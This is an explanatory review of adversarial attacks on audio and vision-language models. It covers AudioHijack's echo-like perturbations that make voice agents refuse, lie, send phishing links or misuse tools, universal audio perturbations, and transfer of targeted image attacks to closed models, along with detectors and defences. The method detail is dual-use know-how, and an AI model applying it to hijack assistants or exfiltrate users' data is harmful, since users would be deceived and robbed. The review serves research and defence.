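The penalty raised success by 11 to 33 percentage points for perturbations computed for one request, but by only 1 to 14 points for those computed for many. Training on varied requests evidently accounts for most of the success, and the penalty helps most when the attacker has few examples.

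To make the change sound natural, AudioHijack replaces each reading of the waveform with a weighted sum of recent readings, which is also how a room produces an echo. Most attacks instead add a separate noise signal to the recording. AudioHijack's optimisation starts with the weights of a real room's echo and adjusts them, with a penalty for moving too far from the original values. Since the perturbation consists of delayed copies of the recording, it gets louder and quieter along with the recording.

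### Results on thirteen open models

Chen and colleagues tried to make 13 open models produce ten target replies. In these replies, the model claimed it couldn't hear the audio, refused the request, stated a falsehood (for example, that scientists had proved the Earth flat), passed on a phishing link or took on a persona such as a pirate. They tested each pairing of model and target with 100 new requests, some written and some spoken, for a total of 13,000 trials. They counted how often the exact target words appeared. They also used three language models to judge whether each reply showed the intended behaviour.

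Averaged across the models, the exact target words appeared in 89% to 95% of trials, depending on the kind of behaviour, and the behaviour itself appeared in 84% to 94%. Models sometimes refuse a request or misreport a recording without any attack, but they would seldom use the exact target words, so chance explains little of this result.

The experiments paired each target with one randomly chosen 15-second recording, so the 13,000 trials used only about 130 altered recordings, one for each model and target. The trials therefore provide a lot of evidence about how success varies between requests, but less than their number suggests about how it varies between recordings.

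The attack produced the intended behaviour in only 15% to 42% of trials on SpeechGPT, compared with an average above 90% on the other models. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SpeechGPT's vocabulary of just 1,000 sound tokens, which limits the changes an attacker can make. That is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three discrete-token models that differ in many other ways, and they didn't vary the vocabulary size within one model. Shrinking the vocabulary as a defence would also lose acoustic detail.

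Three of the models can operate tools, and Chen and colleagues tried to make these run web searches, download files and send emails. They counted a trial as successful only if the model called the tool, wrote the call in valid syntax and supplied the right details. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the target. The lowest was for a two-step task in which the model had to list the user's calendar entries and then email them to the attacker. Ultravox-v5 did this in 95% of trials and Phi-4-Multimodal in 83%, but Voxtral-Mini did so in only 59%. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, an ordinary product feature that stopped many otherwise successful attacks.

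The attack worked less often in longer recordings. With 15 seconds of altered sound in a one-minute clip, Gemma-3n, a small open model from Google, in 97% of trials responded that it could not hear the audio. In a ten-minute clip, the same amount of altered sound worked in 58% of trials. The drop is consistent with the perturbation competing for attention with the far larger number of ordinary audio tokens in a longer clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%, so length gives only limited protection.

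### Commercial voice agents

For each kind of behaviour, Chen and colleagues then took 50 trials that had worked on their own copies of the open models and sent the altered recordings through APIs to three commercial agents, one offered by Microsoft's Azure cloud service and two by Mistral. The figures give the share of trials that produced the intended behaviour.

| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
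|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, Chen and colleagues computed the perturbations on an open version of the same model. The results for these two models mainly show whether a company's own set-up interferes with the attack, for example through the unknown format in which it describes tools to the model. Success ranged from 52% to 98%, so the set-up blocked some attacks but far from all.

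Voxtral Small is a better test of transfer. It has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini, on which Chen and colleagues computed the perturbations, but a different language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. The success rate fell to between 14% and 65%. The phishing-link attack succeeded least often, probably because the model has to reproduce the link character for character, while it can refuse in many different wordings. Some refusals might also have happened without the perturbation, and Chen and colleagues give no refusal rate for unaltered recordings on these agents.

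With 50 trials per behaviour, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The trials also used only recordings that had already succeeded on the local model, which makes these rates higher than they would be for freshly made perturbations. A real attacker could select recordings in the same way, though.

All the agents had audio encoders related to the one the attack used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations don't transfer well between model families, and they didn't test phones or smart speakers.

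Some press accounts suggested otherwise. Futurism, a technology news site, opened its report with hackers using a podcast to hijack the reader's smart speaker or phone and reach private photos and bank accounts. It explained only further down that the attackers needed the model's weights. The headline of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* omitted this requirement. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), also omitted it and extended the finding to smart speakers. "Inaudible" is misleading too, because the altered recordings are ordinary audible sound and the attack relies on listeners mistaking the alteration for an echo.

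Futurism rightly points out that many commercial products run on open models, so attackers' need for a model's weights protects fewer products than it may seem to. It also quotes Microsoft, which told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the study tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", whereas in practice models are often part of larger applications. Microsoft added that it offers developers tools and guidance for adding further protection. Its description of the trials is accurate, but it didn't dispute the results or offer evidence that the further protection would stop the attack. Chen and colleagues had informed both Microsoft and Mistral of the weakness. Mistral didn't respond to the magazine.

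### Defences against AudioHijack

Warning the model did very little to stop the attack. Chen and colleagues added a prompt to Voxtral-Mini that described the attack and gave examples of ordinary and hijacked replies. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviours, even though the attack had not been adapted to the warning. The rate fell further for refusals and phishing links.

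They also had the model check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This caught 28% of the hijacked replies and wrongly flagged 4% of the ordinary ones. It missed nearly all the hijacked replies that refused the request or claimed not to hear, which look like genuine replies. It caught openly malicious replies more often.

Other detectors examine how the model responds to the recording. One hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the output probabilities change, on the theory that adversarial effects are easily disrupted. It scored between 0.71 and 0.85, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Another detector, which other researchers had designed for speech recognisers, resamples or filters the recording and compares the results. It scored below 0.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that resampling and filtering fail to remove echo-like perturbations.

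The best detector used the attack's effect on the model's attention. It subtracted the model's attention to the user's request from its attention to the recording across the model's layers, and a simple classifier learned to use the resulting patterns to distinguish altered recordings from unaltered ones. Of the recordings it flagged, 98% were altered (a precision of 0.98), and it flagged 93% of the altered recordings (a recall of 0.93).

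Chen and colleagues then lowered one setting in the attack so that it required less attention to the recording. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by at most 10 percentage points. An attack that included the detector's output in its loss would be a harder test and might evade the detector more often.

Precision also depends on how common altered recordings are. If the test used equal numbers of altered and ordinary recordings, the original figures imply false alarms on about 1.9% of ordinary ones. On a service where one recording in 1,000 is altered, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for each altered recording it caught. An operator could still use the detector to decide when a tool call needs the user's confirmation, since a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary confirmation request.

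### One perturbation for any speech

AudioHijack computes gradients through the entire model, but Ziv and colleagues needed only the audio encoder. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba that uses Whisper's encoder. For each command, they made one fixed perturbation that they could add to anyone's speech. To avoid the gap between audio and text embeddings, they used a recording of a synthetic voice speaking the command as the target. They adjusted the perturbation until adding it to other recordings produced nearly the same embeddings as the target.

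The encoder outputs a sequence of embeddings, one for each frame, so the attack compares them frame by frame:

loss = average over frames of (1 − cosine similarity between the altered recording's embedding and the target's)

The perturbation has to make every frame match the corresponding moment of the spoken command, whatever the original speaker is saying at the time. This is stricter than comparing one summary embedding for the whole recording, because the words have to come in the right order.

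Ziv and colleagues computed the perturbations on recorded audiobooks and tested them on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections. They counted a success only if the model's transcript matched the command exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. The average success rate across the three collections was 92.6% for "Unlock the door" and 91.5% for "I will delete your data". It was 72.8% for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", even though they accepted spellings such as "Quinn". The lowest result, 61.0%, was for the wake phrase on one-second clips. Random noise with the same limit never produced any of the commands, so the computed pattern caused the effect.

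An exact transcript shows that the model interpreted the recording as the command. The tests included no door lock or other tool, so they don't show what an assistant would do next. A system that asks for confirmation or recognises the owner's voice might not act on the command.

For the same number of optimisation steps, attacking the encoder alone took about two minutes, compared with seven and a half for an attack through the full model. It also used half the memory. Ziv and colleagues compared only time and memory use, so it remains unclear whether attacking the encoder alone is as effective.

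They argue that other products with the same encoder would also be vulnerable. This is plausible but untested, because they attacked only one model. The closest evidence is the result for Voxtral Small, where a shared encoder was enough for part of the effect to carry over. However, AudioHijack computes its perturbations through the language model, so it may depend on that model more than an encoder-only attack would.

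### Why perturbations rarely carried over between recognisers

Transfer, which researchers had come to treat as the standard way to attack an image model without its weights, mostly failed on audio models. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition and speaker identification, found that few studies had tested whether computed perturbations transferred, and that most of those had failed to show it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) found only limited transfer between two recognisers of different design. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reported that targeted attacks on the recogniser DeepSpeech2 failed to transfer even between copies that differed only in their random training seed.

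In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why adversarial perturbations transfer poorly between speech recognisers. They built a deliberately simple recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine and trained five copies in the same way. They computed perturbations that made each copy mistake one digit for another, then tested them on the other four copies. They counted a transfer as successful only if the other copy gave the same wrong digit. They then changed one part of the design at a time, retrained the copies and repeated the test.

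| Change to the recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| No change | 42% |
| Fixed sound-processing step replaced with trainable layers | 60% |
| Recurrent network replaced with a convolutional layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip, not a character per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer word sequences | 4% |
| Pictures of digits in place of recordings | 19% |

Removing the recurrent network, which processes frames in order and carries a memory from each one to the next, roughly doubled the rate at which perturbations made for one model also fooled another. The kind of output mattered more, since nearly every perturbation transferred when the models output one label per clip, but almost none did when they output longer sequences.

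A target phrase is less likely than a single label to transfer to another model, largely because every character has to carry over. Suppose each character has a 90% chance of carrying over, independently of the rest. A single label with the same chance would transfer 90% of the time, a phrase of 10 characters 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a phrase of 30 characters only about 4% of the time. A perturbation can therefore transfer quite well at each point in the recording and still fail to produce the sentence the attacker wanted.

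Abdullah and colleagues flattened images of handwritten digits into one long row of values and ran them through the speech recogniser, which is nothing like how an image model works. The test shows that attacks don't fail to transfer simply because the input is sound, but it doesn't show that pictures are harder to attack than recordings.

Their model was also tiny, with about 250,000 weights. On DeepSpeech, a recogniser of realistic size, transfer stayed at 0% whichever part they changed, which they attribute to DeepSpeech's complexity. The experiment therefore identifies factors that affect transfer in a simple system, but doesn't show how much each one contributes in a real one.

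*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) had already offered a different explanation, that many perturbations fit one model too closely. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise while computing its perturbations so that only robust ones survived. These carried over from Kaldi, an open speech toolkit, to the commercial recogniser iFlytek. The two explanations could both be true, since a more robust perturbation would be more likely to succeed at each character, but long phrases would still be harder than short ones.

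### Newer recognisers and tests from 2026

Whisper and other newer recognisers use transformers instead of recurrent networks, and Abdullah and colleagues' results suggest that this should make attacks transfer more easily. Many are also first trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that attacks, including targeted ones, transfer especially well between recognisers trained this way, so the older finding applies only to certain designs.

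Two studies from June 2026 reached different results on whether perturbations transfer between model designs. In one, *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations transferred between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both of which learn from unlabelled speech and then use CTC. The word error rate rose from 2% to as much as 19%, and perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 did about twice as much damage as those computed on HuBERT. The perturbations had almost no effect on the small version of Whisper, where four versions of the attack all left the error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of the normal 4%.

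*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from Whisper to other models. Most attacks adjust the waveform directly, but this one changes features of the sound and rebuilds the recording from them. Perturbations computed on the small Whisper model transferred to a smaller and a larger Whisper, and to recognisers based on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They did more damage than the other attacks in the comparison, even against recognisers with defences. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because transfer can work from model A to model B and fail from B to A. But they make it unsafe to assume that a difference in design alone will prevent transfer.

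The clearest evidence of strong transfer comes from tests between public models and copies trained further from them. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations using only four public speech recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, and tested them on copies that they had trained further on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The perturbations raised the copies' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Copies remained vulnerable even after further training on up to 1,000 hours of speech. A company that adapts a public recogniser therefore gets little protection from keeping its own weights secret.

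In all these 2026 tests, an attack succeeds if it damages the transcript in any way, which is much easier than making another model write a chosen sentence. The results show that speech perturbations can transfer between models, but targeted transfer between unrelated large models remains largely unproven. The 14% success rate for phishing links on Voxtral Small suggests that forcing exact wording is still difficult even when the models share an encoder.

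Nafez and colleagues also tested a defence. During the further training, they included recordings perturbed against the public model and penalised the copy when a perturbation changed its internal features. The average error rate under attack fell from 92.6% to 27.8%. On ordinary recordings it rose from 16.4% to 18.9%, a modest increase but one that would affect every user. An attacker who knew the method could use it to train a substitute model on other data, then compute perturbations on the substitute. In tests on Polish and Portuguese, these perturbations raised the error rate of the defended models to between 37% and 49%, compared with 17% to 33% for perturbations computed on the public model.

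## Transfer experiments: from public models to closed ones

Targeted attacks on images often transfer from one model family to another, though attacks on speech seldom do. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered 100 photographs using only public encoders. Three closed models from OpenAI, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, then gave descriptions that resembled the attackers' chosen target in 94% or 95% of cases. The best earlier attack in the same test succeeded in 42% of cases on GPT-4o. The new attack succeeded in only 29% of cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic.

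### The standard experiment

Later papers have largely copied the test that Li and colleagues used for their method, M-Attack. Researchers take ordinary photographs, usually from a set made for a 2017 adversarial-attack competition, and pair each one with a target picture, such as a child eating cake. As in the encoder attacks described earlier, they compute a perturbation that brings the photograph's embedding close to the target's, but they do this on several public encoders at once. They then send the altered photograph to the closed model and ask for a description.

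The model's answers are free-form, which makes them difficult to score. Li and colleagues used two methods. In the first, they wrote several keywords by hand for each target ("kid, eating, cake"), had GPT-4o check how many the description matched, and reviewed a fifth of its decisions themselves. A description of a boy beside a birthday cake would match two of the three. In the second, they had the attacked model describe the real target as well, and a judge model scored how similar the two descriptions were, with any score above 0.3 counted as a success.

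Under the attack, GPT-4o usually described something like the target, but rarely the whole scene. The attack succeeded 95% of the time by the judge's score. By keyword matching, it succeeded 82% of the time if one keyword was enough, 54% if at least half had to match and 13% if all of them did. The paper's headline figure of over 90% therefore uses the most generous of the four rules. At least 13 of the 95 pictures that passed the judge produced descriptions with no matching keywords.

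Few of the successes the judge counts are due to chance. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran AttackVLM, a 2023 attack that hardly ever works on current closed models. The judge counted at most 5% of its images as successes, but 11% to 18% of the descriptions matched a keyword, presumably because some keywords fit many photographs.

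### How the set-up changes the rate

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) set the judge's threshold at 0.5, a score they take to mean that the two descriptions share a main subject. At that threshold, M-Attack succeeded in only 22% to 54% of cases on six closed models. Those models were also newer than the ones Li and colleagues attacked, so it's unclear how much of the difference in success rates comes from the threshold.

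The perturbation budget matters at least as much. The success rates in the table use the 0.3 rule. Zhao and colleagues developed M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack, in the same laboratory as the original.

| Attack and closed model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| M-Attack on Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| M-Attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |
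| M-Attack-V2 on Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |

Most headline figures are for a perturbation budget of 16/255. Halving it barely reduces the number of successful attacks on Grok 4.7, but eliminates about a third of them on GPT-6 Astra and most of them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Tests on small image sets seem to overstate how often the attacks succeed. When Zhao and colleagues moved from 100 image pairs to 1,000, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 60% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 61% on GPT-6 Luna. Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 85.5% across six closed models on 100 pairs and 75.0% on 1,000. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and an easy set of pictures would raise the rates on every model.

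Tuning on the closed models could also contribute. Jia and colleagues chose several of their attack's settings by checking which worked best for 100 pairs on the same six closed models. Zhao and colleagues selected their surrogates partly by results on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Both groups used closed models' answers to design their attacks, although the attacks never use those models' gradients. Zhao and colleagues' choice of surrogates still worked on models released later, which is a fairer test.

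Results also vary between repeated runs. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, the tables in Zhao and colleagues list 58%, 72% and 76% under what appear to be the same settings. They used the services' default sampling, so a model can answer differently each time it is given the same picture. A 10-point gap between two attacks on GPT-6 Luna is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

The choice of images affects how often attacks succeed. Zhao and colleagues found that successful attacks tended to use neat targets with the subject near the centre. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against Claude 3.7 with 67% of ordinary photographs, 73% of aerial images and 83% of chest X-rays. Perhaps an X-ray contains less that could interfere with the false content.

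### Why ensembles and crops help

A perturbation that closely matches the target on a public surrogate encoder can still fail on another model. Li and colleagues compared several ways of matching images. Matching the whole photograph to the whole target gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on closed models, because the changes it produced were largely specific to the surrogates.

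Using an ensemble of surrogates steers an attack away from changes that work on only one model. Suppose one change raises the similarity to the target by 0.30 on surrogate A but has no effect on B and C, while another raises it by 0.15 on all three. An attack optimized on A alone would select the first. An attack optimized on the average of all three would select the second, because the first raises the average by only 0.10. The second change is also more likely to work on a closed model. When Li and colleagues removed the ensemble from M-Attack, its success fell by 40%.

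Random crops do the same job within a single surrogate. At each step, M-Attack cuts out a random part of the photograph, enlarges it to full size and compares that part with the target. This moves the content relative to the encoder's grid of patches, so a change that works only at one exact alignment earns little. Patterns that remain recognisable from many positions survive. The full objective averages over both sources of variation:

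maximise the average, over surrogates E and crops T, of cos( E(T(x + δ)), E(t) )

Here x is the photograph, δ is the perturbation and t is the target. Cropping the photograph was essential. M-Attack may also crop the target, but this made little difference. Rotating or shifting the photograph also gave decent results.

The failures fit this account. Perturbations from older attacks looked much like evenly spread noise, without recognisable details. When these attacks failed on Gemini 2.0, the model gave a vague description, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 45% to 76% of cases. In those cases, the perturbation had affected the model's description without making it describe the target.

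Zhao and colleagues found that cropping also has a drawback, since two crops that overlap heavily can give almost unrelated gradients. Once the overlap falls below about 80%, the cosine similarity of the gradients is under 0.1. This happens because even a small shift changes what every patch contains. Much of each step in M-Attack therefore goes in a direction that the next step doesn't support.

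M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of several crops before each step. If each gradient is a shared direction plus noise that depends on the crop, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one crop and ρ is the correlation between the noise in different crops. With no correlation, ten crops cut the variance to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.1 they cut it to 0.19 of the original, and even 100 crops only bring it down to about 0.11. Most of the benefit therefore comes early. On GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 62% with 5 crops to 70% with 40.

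M-Attack-V2 also adds pictures similar to the target, so that the attack aims at a small region of embedding space instead of a single embedding. Removing both crop averaging and these extra pictures lowered success on GPT-6 Astra from 68% to 49%. Reusing gradients from earlier steps, the method's third addition, made no clear difference on that model.

Jia and colleagues match parts of pictures more explicitly. Their attack groups each picture's patches into ten clusters, then pairs the photograph's clusters with the target's so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. It gives less weight to clusters that have no good counterpart. It also computes the perturbation on copies with altered brightness and colour balance. On 100 pairs, removing the cluster matching reduced average success from 85.5% to 69.2%, and removing the altered copies reduced it to 67.5%. Replacing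 those copies with ones made by Admix, an older method, gave 81.8%, so varying the copies seems to matter more than how they are varied.

All these techniques favor changes that keep working when something irrelevant varies, but the variation has to include something that resembles the closed model. Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of CLIP encoders that divide pictures into patches of different sizes. With two encoders that use 14-pixel patches, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o 94% of the time but on Claude 3.7 only 6% of the time, a result that on its own would have made Claude 3.7 look nearly immune. With two that use 32-pixel patches, the rates were 79% and 70%. A mixed set of four reached 99% and 67%.

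### From M-Attack to the models of 2026

Two months after M-Attack, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* that targeted perturbations also transferred to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in tests of object recognition and question answering. They also found fixed patterns that misled several closed models across many images. High transfer was therefore not limited to one laboratory or to captions.

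The next table compares M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on 100 pairs, with a budget of 16/255 and the 0.3 rule. The M-Attack figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 come from Li and colleagues, and the rest from Zhao and colleagues.

| Closed model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
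| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |

In 2025 OpenAI's models were the easiest to mislead and Anthropic's the hardest. By 2026 the order had reversed. M-Attack, an unchanged method, now does far better on Claude than it used to and far worse on OpenAI's flagship. The judge did change between the older and newer models, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, but a stricter or more lenient judge would have moved both companies' rates in the same direction. (GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own descriptions, which is not ideal.)

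Jia and colleagues independently found the same order. They tested every attack in the table on 1,000 pairs, using the stricter 0.5 rule and the same five surrogates. MPCAttack is a competing method from earlier in 2026, and IAU-FOA is their own.

| Closed model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 25% | 56% |
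| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 32% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55% | 71% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 62% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 72% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 68% | 76% |

The GPT-5.6 models resisted best, with GPT-5.6 Luna ahead of the others against all three attacks, though the strongest attack still misled Luna more than half the time. The reason for this resistance is unknown outside OpenAI. The company may have trained its encoder against such attacks, or it may have adopted an encoder less like the public ones. A less similar encoder would offer weaker protection than training, because attackers could look for better surrogates. There is already some evidence that this can work. When Zhao and colleagues added two models of other kinds to their CLIP encoders, M-Attack-V2's success rate rose from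 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't seem to explain much of the resistance. IAU-FOA averaged 86% on six open models not used as surrogates, and 75% on six closed ones.

Reasoning gave models very little protection, since more thought about an image can't easily correct for an encoder that has misread it. M-Attack succeeded 35% of the time on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and 37% without it. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, and 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. In one example, o3 flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain, inspected it and still gave an answer close to the target.

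The attacks also need less computation than before. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, trained a network called SPARK on 50,400 image pairs to produce a perturbation directly, without computing gradients for each new picture. It succeeded 54.9% of the time on six open models. MPCAttack succeeded less often and needed about a hundred times as much computation. SPARK's output is also a good starting point for slower attacks. One of them, PRAFAttack, reached 63.4% in 50 steps when it started from that output, compared with 61.6% in 300 steps from random noise. SPARK brought similar gains on kinds of objects it had not been trained on. Shahgir and colleagues point out that this speed would help people protect large picture collections from automated scraping, though it would also help attackers.

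### When any wrong answer counts

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested untargeted attacks, which aim only to spoil a description. They succeeded on 80.0% of pictures with GPT-4o, 66.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% with GPT-5.4. (This is not the team behind the death cap photograph.) The GPT-5.4 figure shouldn't be compared directly with the much lower rates above, which were for targeted attacks.

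A judge model decided whether each attack on a description had succeeded, and it may have counted some harmless changes of wording as successes. On the open model InternVL3, the weakest attack in the comparison scored 13.4%, so such changes can account for at most 13.4 percentage points of any attack's score on that model. The grounding-driven attack scored 41.2% on InternVL3 using one surrogate. For the closed models, Zhang and colleagues used three surrogates and randomly varied the input.

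They also attribute weak transfer to models relying on different parts of a picture. They took the fifth of the patches that each model weighted most heavily and measured the overlap between models, as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Between SigLIP and a small CLIP encoder, the overlap was 0.095. If each model's fifth were picked at random, the two sets would on average share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%, an overlap of 0.11, so by this measure the encoders agreed no better than chance. Attention maps are an uncertain guide to what a model uses, but the result suggests how a perturbation concentrated on the patches one encoder weights heavily could miss those another depends on.

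The parts of a picture that match its caption are a steadier target. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to locate these parts and compared them with the regions that LLaVA, an open vision-language model, relied on. The overlap was 0.223, about twice what chance would produce. Hiding these patches also damaged captions more than hiding the same number of random patches. Their attack therefore spreads a fifth of its perturbation budget evenly and concentrates the rest on the patches that best match the caption.

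This makes the paper's budget of 8/255 an average rather than a cap. Every pixel value has an allowance of at least 1.6 steps, and one that is twice as relevant as average may change by 1.6 + 2 × 6.4 = 14.4 steps, nearly double the stated budget. The changes therefore fall where a viewer is most likely to look, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those of attacks that keep every value within 8 steps. The rival attacks, with the same stated budget, reached at most 64.3% on GPT-4o.

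### Images that failed to transfer

Transfer looks far weaker when the attacker wants to change what a model does. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues worked with more than 40 open models and optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests. The images reliably changed the behaviour of the models they were optimised on, but had little or no effect on others.

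Adversarial images transferred poorly between models, even when the models had the same vision encoder or the same language model, and attacking several models together did not generally help. Images transferred partially only between models that started from identical weights and had slightly different training data, and between stages of one model's training. Attacking a larger group of very similar models improved transfer to another model of the same kind, but outsiders usually can't obtain models that similar to a closed one.

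Knowing the encoder is enough for an attacker who wants to make one picture pass for another, but the finding about shared encoders suggests that it may not be enough for one who wants to change the model's behaviour. An image that changes behaviour may produce embeddings unlike those of any photograph, and how a language model responds to those depends on its own weights. Researchers have since claimed in several papers to have made behavioural attacks that transfer, so the 2024 result doesn't establish that such attacks are impossible.

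### Does one explanation fit both results?

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on shared input data can transfer between models, but attacks on a model's private representations transfer only if the two models' representations happen to align.

Two tiny models illustrate how an attack on the input can transfer when an attack on a model's internal numbers doesn't. Both models turn an input into two internal numbers and then compute an output. Model A outputs its first internal number. Model B stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so it outputs its second. The two models give identical outputs for every input, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. But adding 1 to the first internal number raises A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

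Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on real models. For image classifiers and language models, they built attacks on internal representations that worked on the attacked model but failed on others. For vision-language models, they built input-level attacks that transferred. Representation attacks on these models also transferred when the models' image embeddings had a similar geometry after the projector.

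On this view, the images that Schaeffer and colleagues made act on a private representation, because they exploit how one language model responds to unusual embeddings. M-Attack transfers because it adds content that other encoders can recognise. Public and closed encoders have probably learned from similar photographs and captions, so they tend to identify the same things as cakes. Nothing comparable makes two language models respond alike to embeddings that were absent from both models' training.

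Several results support this. Zhao and colleagues saw clearer shapes from the target in the perturbations that succeeded, while Li and colleagues saw mostly uniform noise in those that failed. Matching the whole picture produced the highest similarity in the surrogate models but transferred worst, which suggests that the attack overfitted to representations specific to those models.

The distinction isn't sharp, though. Both kinds of attack change pixels and compute the change through a model's internal representations. They differ in whether other models can be expected to interpret the changed pixels in the same way, which is hard to know in advance. The exception for similar geometry makes the theory fit more cases, but outsiders can't measure a closed model's geometry, so for such models the theory mostly explains results after they have been obtained.

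Even when an attack targets meaning that models share, transfer also depends on how well the attack is optimised. AttackVLM and M-Attack both try to make one picture pass for another, but AttackVLM succeeded on only 2% of pictures with GPT-4o, while M-Attack's better optimisation raised that to 95%. Only a year or so earlier, in 2024, it was still reasonable to conclude that targeted pictures don't transfer to closed models. Behavioural attacks may also have failed partly because of the methods used, although the number of models that Schaeffer and colleagues tried makes this less likely.

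The two lines of research differ in other ways. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would work with many requests, while M-Attack computes a new perturbation for each picture and needs only a roughly similar description. Testing both goals with the same surrogates, budget and victim models would show how much of the gap comes from the goal itself. Until then, the explanation from shared and private representations seems broadly right for the large contrast, but it doesn't predict the success rate of any particular attack.

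### What a captioning test leaves open

An attack's success rate against a closed model applies to the version the researchers queried. Zhao and colleagues warn that rates may shift as providers update their models, and the reversal between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how much they can change in about a year. A company can also change its encoder or image processing without announcing it, so an old figure may no longer apply even if the product's name is the same.

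Nearly all the targeted rates above come from asking models to describe a picture, which Jia and colleagues limited to 25 words. A description that short can name the false subject and leave out everything the model still recognizes. If the original picture showed a dog, for example, the model might still have found it when asked. In the CrossVLAD tests, an attack that nearly always produced the false caption seldom misled the model on all four tasks. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 got every target keyword into the description for only 20% of pictures, so the descriptions evidently omit much of each target scene.

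The usual test picture is only 224 pixels wide, far smaller than a phone photograph, and researchers send it directly to the model through a programming interface. A consumer app may resize the picture, add its own instructions or search the web before answering. The ETH Zurich researchers who made the death cap photograph asked deployed assistants specific questions, which is closer to how people would encounter such a picture.

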